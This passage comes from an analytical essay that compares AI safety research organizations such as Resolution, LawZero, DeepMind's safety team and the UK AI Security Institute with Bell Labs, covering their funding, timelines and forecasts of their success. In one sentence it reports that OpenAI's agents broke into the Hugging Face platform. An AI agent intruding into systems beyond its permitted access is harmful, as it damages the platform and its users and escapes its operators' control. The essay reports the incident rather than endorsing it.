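LawZero therefore has a clear problem and a product in mind, but the product would guard agents that other companies build. Those companies would have to accept a check that slows their products and sometimes stops them, from an organization they don't control. LawZero has no equivalent of Western Electric to put its work into use, though a law or an insurer might eventually give AI companies a reason to adopt it.

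The largest of the newer independents launched in June 2026 as Sequent. *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* explains that it became Resolution two weeks later because a former colleague of Irving, its leader, had just started a company with the same name. Resolution aims to find principled reasons, from both theory and experiment, to expect that an AI system that behaves well in tests will also behave well when nobody can check. *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports a $160 million grant from a single foundation, more than Resolution had at first hoped to raise, six weeks after their first conversation. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. By September Resolution was advertising for philosophers, according to Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*.

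No golden-age lab got its money so easily, but Resolution's may not last long. At $1 million per person per year, including computing, the full grant would support a staff of 60 for about two years and eight months, and the base grant for less than two years. Spending will be lower while the staff is still growing, and higher if the researchers use a lot of AI. The researchers are free of fundraising only for a while, since Resolution hopes to raise more from several sources once it has results to show.

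Other nonprofits spread the risk more. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists several donors to a safety research group. ALTER (2026), a small Israeli nonprofit, expects to have funding until the end of 2028. But Coefficient Giving supports both of them and Resolution, so all three would suffer if it changed its priorities. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. A critic could say, as with Janelia, that a dominant company's profits are paying for the research after all.

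The next wave of money is tied even more closely to the AI industry. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, objects that independent scrutiny is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations." Anthropic has since filed to go public. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, aims to invest at least $1 billion in a year across several areas, including AI resilience. The objection is serious because if AI shares fall, donors will have less to give to the groups that watch the companies, however great the danger is then. Donors who still hold the shares may also prefer research that doesn't hurt the share price.

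Independent organizations have trouble getting close to real problems, but companies sometimes invite them in. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a nonprofit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, to help investigate. Without an invitation, a nonprofit has to study whatever models it can get. Resolution expects some of the best models to go long periods without being widely available, and expects companies to share them only with groups that have good security.

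Getting results used is harder still. Resolution argues that none of the existing nonprofits that work on alignment theory has yet changed how companies build their most advanced systems. Its founders had an interest in saying so, since they were making the case for another nonprofit, but they know the field well and several of them came from one of these nonprofits. Resolution plans to publish openly and work with companies where their interests match. It has not joined one because it thinks research inside companies has narrowed to a few mostly experimental approaches, and because it wants to be able to raise the alarm ("We might need to yell") if it finds only obstacles. Keeping that freedom, which Bell Labs never needed, leaves Resolution without an equivalent of Western Electric, which manufactured what Bell Labs designed.

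### Government institutes

A government can fund research without a monopoly or a donor, as Britain's did at the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge. The UK's AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce that started with £100 million of public money in 2023. The institute has also funded outside researchers, including through the £30 million Alignment Project, which its alignment researchers ran. ALTER reports that public money from the institute and the British research agency ARIA supports work on learning theory until about the end of 2027. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up*, an essay on how to organize safety research, cites the institute as an example of fairly large, centrally directed science that still leaves room for pure inquiry.

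The institute's obvious weakness is its exposure to politics. In February 2025 the British government changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security", and a few months later the American government renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A new name needn't change the research, but it shows how soon a new government can redirect it. Alignment theory is easy to cut when it won't produce results for ten years.

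The institute tests companies' models and has studied with Google DeepMind how to monitor AI agents in real use. It gets closer to real problems than most nonprofits do, but it can't order a company to adopt what it learns. It has also had trouble keeping people. Irving, a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, was its chief scientist before he left to lead Resolution, and other members of its alignment team went too. The government evidently had something to offer a researcher like him, but he stayed for less time than the average physicist stayed at Bell Labs.

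| | Bell Labs | Google DeepMind's safety team | Resolution | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays, and for how long | Telephone customers, under a contract that lasted decades | Alphabet, for as long as its executives choose | One foundation, for about two or three years at full size | Taxpayers, as long as ministers agree |
| Closeness to real problems | Very close: the telephone network | Very close: Gemini and Google's own agents | Limited by access to companies' models | Fairly close, through tests and joint projects |
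| Who can use the results | Western Electric and the operating companies | The teams that build Gemini | Companies, if persuaded | Ministers, and companies if persuaded |
| Power to attract talent | Strong, with few rivals | Strong, with many rivals | Good pay for a nonprofit, but no company shares | Has hired senior people and lost some |
| Time available | Decades | Usually plans three months to five years ahead | Expects two or three decisive years | The same AI timetable, plus elections |

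### A few years instead of decades

Bell Labs took about 30 years to bring a cellular network to testing. Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's safety team, says in the interview *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety* that the team usually looks between three months and five years ahead. Resolution thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, may arrive within a few years, and it treats the next two or three years as critical.

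But much of the best work at the old labs was faster than that. Bardeen and Brattain found the transistor effect less than two years after Shockley asked why earlier attempts had failed, and PARC had a working Alto three years after it opened. Both built on earlier work, but so does a safety organization founded today. Making an invention reliable and getting it into use usually took longer. The first silicon transistor, for example, came more than six years after the first germanium one. A short timetable is therefore hardest on organizations that have nobody to apply their results, which is more true of the nonprofits than of DeepMind.

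Short timelines also make one of the old conditions, long-term funding, less important. Almost nobody can promise a lab 30 years of funding without a monopoly or a large endowment, but a foundation can promise three years, and Allen's eight years of funding for Interval would have been more than enough. If the researchers are right about the timetable, these organizations don't need the long-term funding that critics say can't be had again.

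If they are wrong, the organizations may have planned badly. Resolution intends to hire experienced people and doesn't currently plan to train early-career researchers, which its founders worry could harm the field. That choice makes sense if there are three years to go, but over 15 years it would leave the field short of the people Bell Labs got by hiring new PhDs. For now, the field seems to lack founders more than money. Resolution already considers the supply of experienced researchers who could found new groups a bottleneck, and Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is a public appeal for people to start ambitious safety projects.

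Time pressure strengthens the case for Mervin Kelly's mixed teams. Resolution points out that if separate groups share ideas every six months, they will have very few exchanges before superintelligence arrives. Three years would allow only six, and people in one building can have that many in a week. Resolution gives the example of debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue and a judge picks the winner. Game theory can show that honest arguments win in the end, but someone who understands how neural networks learn has to judge whether training would ever get there.

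### AI agents and the size of the staff

AI agents might make up for some of the lost time. Suppose that writing code, running experiments and working out proofs take up 70% of a research project, and agents do these ten times faster, while choosing the problem and checking the results take as long as before. The project then takes 37% of its old time, so researchers could do about eight years of old-style research in three. The gain depends mainly on how much of the work agents can't do yet. If that share were 10% instead of 30%, researchers could do almost 16 years of old-style research in the same three years.

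Resolution puts research taste in that part, meaning the judgment about which theorem to prove or experiment to run. It hopes that combining theory with experiment will help, because each can expose false progress that the other misses. But its founders aren't confident that automation will work in time. Errors in a definition of what it means for an AI system to be safe may go unnoticed for years, unlike errors in a program, which often show up when it runs.

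AI agents have already changed whom safety teams want to hire. Google DeepMind allows unlimited use of agents in its engineering interviews and expects most candidates who refuse to use them to fail. Agents also weaken an argument for large labs. At Bell Labs' rough odds per person, a lab of 60 people would take about 83 years to make its first Nobel-class discovery. If agents let each person make ten times as many attempts of the same quality, it would take about eight years.

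An organization with a small staff can still be expensive. Resolution expects most of its impact to come from automation, which takes a great deal of computing, and it is preparing to raise at least ten times its original target if the early work goes well. It also needs security good enough for companies to trust it with their best models, and that security costs about the same for one line of research as for ten. The computing and security needs are both reasons to build one large organization, however many people it employs.

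The same agents help companies build more capable AI, so the time available may shrink as research speeds up. Bell Labs owned its equipment and employed its physicists, whereas Resolution will have to rely on AI companies' agents for much of its research labour. Those companies can raise the price, limit access or keep their newest models to themselves, and Resolution may one day need to criticize them.

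## A fair base rate for a safety organization that copies the structure

Comparing a safety organization with Bell Labs point by point gives reasons for hope and doubt, but not a probability of success. To estimate one, forecasters often start with a base rate, the share of similar past attempts that succeeded, and then consider what is unusual about the new attempt.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman saw why base rates help while working on a high-school curriculum in Israel. Everyone on the team guessed how long the project would take, with answers ranging from 18 to 30 months. Then a colleague asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert said that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known this when guessing but had not thought to use it. The expert also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried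 on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, tells this story to introduce reference class forecasting. The forecaster picks a class of similar past projects, looks at the distribution of their results, and estimates where the new project probably falls. Railways, for example, have gone over budget by about 45% on average. The method suits them because governments keep records of their costs, but nobody keeps such records for research labs.

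### The reference class problem

A new safety nonprofit may belong to several classes at once: copies of Bell Labs, start-ups, charities with one large donor, and AI organizations founded in 2026. Each class has its own success rate, and probability theory has no rule for choosing among them. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Flyvbjerg similarly recommends a class broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable to the case being judged.

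It is hard to find a reference class for research labs that is both large and comparable. There are many corporate labs, but most had little in common with Bell Labs. Deliberate copies of Bell Labs and PARC are much more comparable, but only three have a known outcome. According to the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), a forecaster typically needs at least 20 to 30 past projects to get started.

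In *Taboo "Outside View"*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel Kokotajlo suggests calling a comparison an analogy when the sample is small or the similarity is loose. Kokotajlo objects that people use the good reputation of reference class forecasting to lend credibility to what is really intuition. By that standard, a base rate calculated from three labs is an analogy. Calculating it is still useful because it shows how much the answer depends on which labs are included and what counts as success.

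A base rate is also a poor guide to extreme results. Flyvbjerg concedes that forecasting from base rates may miss outcomes outside all precedent, and Bell Labs was nearly such an outcome. The record of copies gives some evidence about the odds of a useful result, but very little about the odds of a breakthrough as important as the transistor.

### Four classes of labs

Most people who admire the golden-age labs use the famous ones as their reference class, usually without saying so. Bell Labs, PARC and the labs at General Electric, DuPont, Kodak and IBM all produced important work, so the success rate is six out of six. Labs get into this class by succeeding, so the rate would be close to 100% whatever the true odds of success were. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) states that a reference class must include unsuccessful projects as well as successful ones,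 and this class contains no unsuccessful labs.

The class of all American corporate labs from 1945 to 1980 includes many failures. Physics Today's *Industrial Research* (1953) describes a government survey of some 2,000 companies that together did about 85% of industrial research and development in 1951. Nobody has counted how many of their labs changed how people elsewhere worked. The rate would be 1% if 20 did and 5% if 100 did.

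Either figure would be too low for a founder copying Bell Labs, because most of these companies were attempting something more modest. In the National Research Council directory *Industrial Research Laboratories of the United States*, Hull (1946) counted 54,321 scientists and engineers on the labs' staffs. More than three-quarters were chemists or engineers, and only 5% were physicists. The directory defined research as learning how to apply scientific facts, and Hull admits that companies often described development as research.

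Fashion also increased the number of labs. Hintz's *Selling the Research Idea* describes how the council used radio talks, magazine articles and tours of famous labs to persuade executives to invest in research. The council's directory grew from 297 entries in 1920 to 2,264 in 1940. Some of that growth came from better coverage, since for each edition the council looked for labs it had missed before, but the campaign probably also led some companies to open labs without much idea of what they wanted from them.

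A founder could narrow this class to the companies that Arora and colleagues call Leaders, those doing research at the scientific frontier. If Leaders were 5% of the 2,000 companies and had all 20 of the successes, their success rate would be 20%. But a company that aimed for the frontier and never reached it might not be classified as a Leader in the data, so narrowing the class could reintroduce survivorship bias.

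Deliberate copies avoid this problem, because their founders announced what they were trying to do before anyone knew the result. The class includes Janelia, which passed the ten-year test, and two labs that failed it, Interval Research and the SAP group that became HARC. It leaves out the central labs that companies modeled on Bell Labs in the 1950s and 1960s, and any later copy that closed before a journalist noticed it. Successful labs are much harder to overlook, so the known cases probably overstate how often copies succeed.

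Several more copies are too young to count. The Arc Institute, a biomedical lab in California, opened in December 2021 with more than $500 million from the Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison and others. It planned to give up to 15 lead scientists eight years of unrestricted funding, and its founders want it to be a Bell Labs for biology, according to Route Fifty's *Silicon Valley's New Obsession* (2022). Arc won't be ten years old until 2031. Counting it sooner if it does something impressive would bias the success rate upward, because most failures wouldn't be counted until they reached ten years. Janelia, Interval and the SAP group all opened more than ten years ago, so this bias doesn't affect the count of three.

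The reference class closest in time to a safety nonprofit is new independent research organizations of any design, including focused research organizations, Arc, LawZero and Resolution. They hire in the same labour market and often depend on the same kind of donor. The Federation of American Scientists reports that such groups have proliferated recently and names a few of their best results, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of groups that tried.

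Counting successes while the organizations are still young causes an error in the other direction, making the class look too bad. Suppose 20 organizations are all four years old and three have already succeeded. The success rate so far is 15%, but if the remaining organizations succeed at the same annual rate, it will be about 33% by the time they are all ten. Nobody knows whether this error is larger than the one from relying on a promoter's list of triumphs, which makes the class look too good.

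### Calculating the rate

Of the four classes, only the deliberate copies share the founder's aim and include known failures. With s successes among n copies, a simple estimate of the success rate is

(s + 0.5) / (n + 1).

The added half keeps a tiny sample from giving an estimate of 0% or 100%. With no cases, the formula gives 50%, and each real case moves the estimate from there. The standard deviation, which measures the uncertainty in an estimate m, is the square root of m(1 − m)/(n + 2).

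For example, two successes among eight copies would give an estimate of 2.5/9, or 28%, with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. If half of all failed copies had left no trace, there would be twelve failures instead of the six visible ones, and the estimate would fall to 2.5/15, or 17%.

The real count of one success in three gives 1.5/4, or 38%, with a standard deviation of about 22 points. A 90% interval runs from 6% to 76%, which is wide enough to include almost every rate that people believe. The next table shows how other ways of counting change the estimate.

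| Way of counting | Successes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Janelia passed; Interval and the SAP group failed | 1 of 3 | 38% |
| Leave out the SAP group, which had only about four years | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Add DEC's research center and Microsoft Research as successful copies | 3 of 5 | 58% |
| Looser test: patents and influential former staff are enough, so Interval passes | 2 of 3 | 63% |
| Stricter test: a Nobel-class discovery made at the lab within ten years | 0 of 3 | 13% |
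| Each known failure stands for two | 1 of 5 | 25% |
| Each known failure stands for four | 1 of 9 | 15% |

Using the same facts about the labs, the estimate rises from 13% to 63% when the definition of success changes. An admirer and a critic could therefore agree about everything that happened at Interval and Janelia and still quote very different rates.

The SAP group was funded too briefly to be a good test of the structure. But a founder estimating the chance that a new lab will succeed has reason to count it, because losing the sponsor is one of the most common ways to fail. Someone who already has ten years of money in the bank has better grounds for leaving it out.

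The starting point matters too. Fifty percent is generous for ambitious research, since Reinhardt puts the success rate of DARPA's programs at about 5 to 10%. A forecaster who started at 10%, and gave that guess as much weight as five labs, would get (1 + 0.5)/(3 + 5), or 19%, from the same three cases.

A sensible estimate of the chance that a well-funded copy passes the ten-year test is 10% to 35%, with 20% as the best single guess. This is the report's own estimate, not a published figure. The top of the range is a little below the plain count because some failed copies have almost certainly gone unrecorded. The bottom allows for many more unrecorded failures than the table does. Nine unrecorded failures for each known one would lower the estimate to about 7%, but that would mean 18 labs had disappeared without trace, which is hard to believe when the founders of recent copies were mostly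 famous or rich.

Historians could improve on this with fairly little work. When the National Research Council revised its directory in 1946, it wrote up to three times to labs that hadn't replied and then dropped them. Historians could list every missing name by comparing the new edition with the 1940 one. Hull warns that some labs disappeared through mergers, so each name would need checking. Repeating this for later editions would recover much of the full list of postwar central labs, including forgotten imitators of Bell Labs.

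### Adjusting the rate for AI safety

Reference class forecasting assumes that a new project will do no better or worse than similar past ones. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) allows adjustments but warns that they can reintroduce the original bias, so a forecaster should make them only on strong evidence. Any founder can think of reasons why a new lab is special, but four differences between a safety organization and the earlier copies are large enough to consider.

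First, safety organizations may have less time, which lowers the rate. Resolution treats the next two or three years as critical, and RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, a new nonprofit, also believes it has only a "limited window". If a copy has a 20% chance of success in ten years, and success is equally likely at any time, its chance in three years is 1 − 0.8^0.3, or about 6%. The true chance may be even lower, because new labs take time to hire people and settle on problems. Janelia published the popular version of its sensors in its seventh year, so it would have failed a three-year test.

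Cheaper experiments and AI agents push the rate back up. Janelia needed a $320 million building before its scientists could do much, while a safety organization can rent computers and begin within weeks. If agents let researchers do in three years what used to take eight, as in the earlier example, the chance of success rises from 6% to about 16%, which recovers most of the loss from the short timetable. This adjustment depends heavily on the example's assumption that agents can speed up 70% of the work.

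A safety organization also has no protected income, but neither did the copies. Interval closed when Paul Allen stopped paying, and the SAP group twice lost its sponsor. A base rate drawn from the copies already reflects insecure funding, so lowering it for that reason would count the same problem twice. The adjustment would make sense for a rate based on Bell Labs, which did have protected income.

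The base rate is hardest to adjust for differences in what counts as success. When Janelia's sensors worked, nerve cells glowed, and biologists could check the result for themselves. RESI wants to define safety for AI systems and design systems with provable guarantees, on the model of cryptography. Other researchers could check the proofs, but they couldn't be sure that the definition covered everything that might go wrong with a system more capable than any they had seen.

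The ten-year test is therefore easier to pass in AI safety than it should be. Many interpretability researchers took up sparse autoencoders, which Google DeepMind's team then found mostly disappointing on practical tasks. A lab that had invented them would have passed the test by changing how outsiders worked. A lab is more likely, perhaps much more likely, to produce something that others adopt than to make AI safer.

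These changes lower the best guess from 20% to about 15% and widen the range to 5% to 30%. This is still the chance of passing the ten-year test, but with less time to do it. If half of the results that pass also make advanced AI safer, the chance that the organization helps with safety is 7 or 8%. The half is a guess, and we can't check it against any past lab.

These figures apply better to an independent nonprofit than to a team like DeepMind's, which is more likely to get its results used but depends on a parent company that a founder can't copy.

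### From a success rate to a decision

A 15% chance of success can be a very good reason to start a lab or a very bad one. Let p be the chance of success, V the value of a success, H the harm from a failure, and A the value of what the same money and people would otherwise produce. Starting the lab makes sense if

pV − (1 − p)H > A.

Suppose a lab costs $100 million, has a 15% chance of a result worth $1 billion to the public, and does no harm if it fails. Its expected value is $150 million. If the same money would do $90 million of good as grants to existing groups, the lab's expected value is $60 million higher, though it will most likely fail.

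Suppose the lab also takes 30 experienced researchers away from work worth $3 million per researcher. That adds $90 million in costs, whether or not the lab succeeds, and leaves it with an expected loss of $30 million. To break even, it would need an 18% chance of success, or less than 4% if a success were worth $5 billion.

People who believe that AI could kill everyone will put V far higher than $5 billion, but that also raises A. If solving a safety problem is worth a trillion dollars, the researchers' present work on it is worth a great deal too. A high V alone therefore doesn't justify a new lab with a low chance of success, because the lab still has to beat what the researchers were doing before.

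It is easier to spread money across many labs than to staff them. If ten independent labs each had a 15% chance of success, there would be an 80% chance that at least one succeeded. But ten labs of the size Resolution plans would need 400 to 800 people, and Resolution already thinks there are too few experienced researchers who could found new groups. The tenth lab would have weaker staff than the first, or would take its staff from the other nine. The labs also wouldn't be independent if one foundation funded most of them, or if they all relied on the same guess about when superintelligence will arrive.

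A failed lab can also waste other people's time. If a well-known organization takes on a problem, other groups may leave it to that organization and might learn only three years later that it made no progress. Publishing dead ends early, as DeepMind's interpretability researchers did, reduces this harm with fewer resources than raising the chance of success would.

### Finding out what a lab adds

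A is the hardest quantity to estimate. Rubin and O'Shea are confident that Janelia passes a "deletion test", meaning that its scientists did work nobody else would have done in the same period. They are probably right, since few universities would employ a team to perfect a fluorescent protein for outside researchers. But the test doesn't account for what else the money could have bought. The 60 additional university researchers that HHMI considered funding would also have done work that nobody else did, and it might have been better.

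Answering that would require a comparison group, which science funders seldom set up. The Institute for Progress' *Science Agencies Need Metascience Units* (2026) says that most ideas for improving science funding lack strong evidence, and recommends that agencies run experiments on themselves. *Experimenting with NIH Funding*, a policy paper on America's main funder of biomedical research, quotes an expert panel in Canada that reviewed practices worldwide: "Many funding practices seem promising but are not substantiated by rigorous evaluations."

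Tsao's plan, which the Federation of American Scientists published, would let funders compare about ten labs after a decade. Because they would all have the same basic structure, the comparison might show which labs were best run, but it couldn't show whether the structure was worth more than university grants totaling $12 billion.

An experiment on whole labs would be too large to run. To tell a 15% success rate from a 30% one by the usual statistical standards, a funder would need about 120 labs in each of two groups. At Tsao's $1.2 billion per lab over ten years, one group would cost more than $140 billion. The structure's success rate will therefore stay uncertain, and anyone who says Bell Labs' methods have been proven, or disproven by history, is claiming more than anyone could know.

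Single features are much easier to test. Arcadia, a biology research company, lists authors alphabetically rather than by rank, according to one of its funders in an interview published by the Federation of American Scientists. Scientists usually compete for the top places on a paper, which gives them a reason to guard their own projects. Every scientist at Arcadia reportedly called the change the biggest "game changer" for working as a team. The funder also found that researchers came back with entirely different proposals when they couldn't publish in journals.

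This is encouraging, but it is a funder's report of what employees said to someone with power over their budgets. It does agree with experience at Janelia, where Rubin and O'Shea also worried that credit based on author order discourages collaboration, and made contributions to other people's projects count in hiring and performance reviews. Neither lab had a comparison group, but one would be easy to arrange. A funder with 240 teams could ask a random half to list authors alphabetically, at almost no cost, and compare how often people in each half joined other people's projects over the next two years.

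A safety organization could try several features of the old labs separately. It could seat theorists next to experimenters, let people drop a topic without explaining themselves to a committee, or send a researcher to work for six months with the engineers who would use a result. Each change takes weeks to make and is easy to undo. An existing team can try it without a new building or $100 million, and a failure takes up very few people's time. For most organizations, this is a better first step than copying the whole of Bell Labs.

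The objection is that some features may work only in combination. A new group leader at Janelia gets money for just two lab members, but Rubin and O'Shea think such a group can do as much as five people at a university, because Janelia's shared staff build instruments, write software and care for animals, and the leader doesn't have to teach or apply for grants. A university that cut its groups to this size and changed nothing else would have weaker groups, and might wrongly conclude that small groups don't work.

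A funder can't test every combination of size, mix of disciplines, length of funding, freedom, management and closeness to users, because even two versions of each of these six features would make 64 combinations. It can still test pairs that seem likely to depend on each other, such as small groups with and without shared engineers. Long funding and freedom to change direction are probably another such pair, since ten years of money is worth less to researchers who have to spend it on the plan they wrote in the first year.
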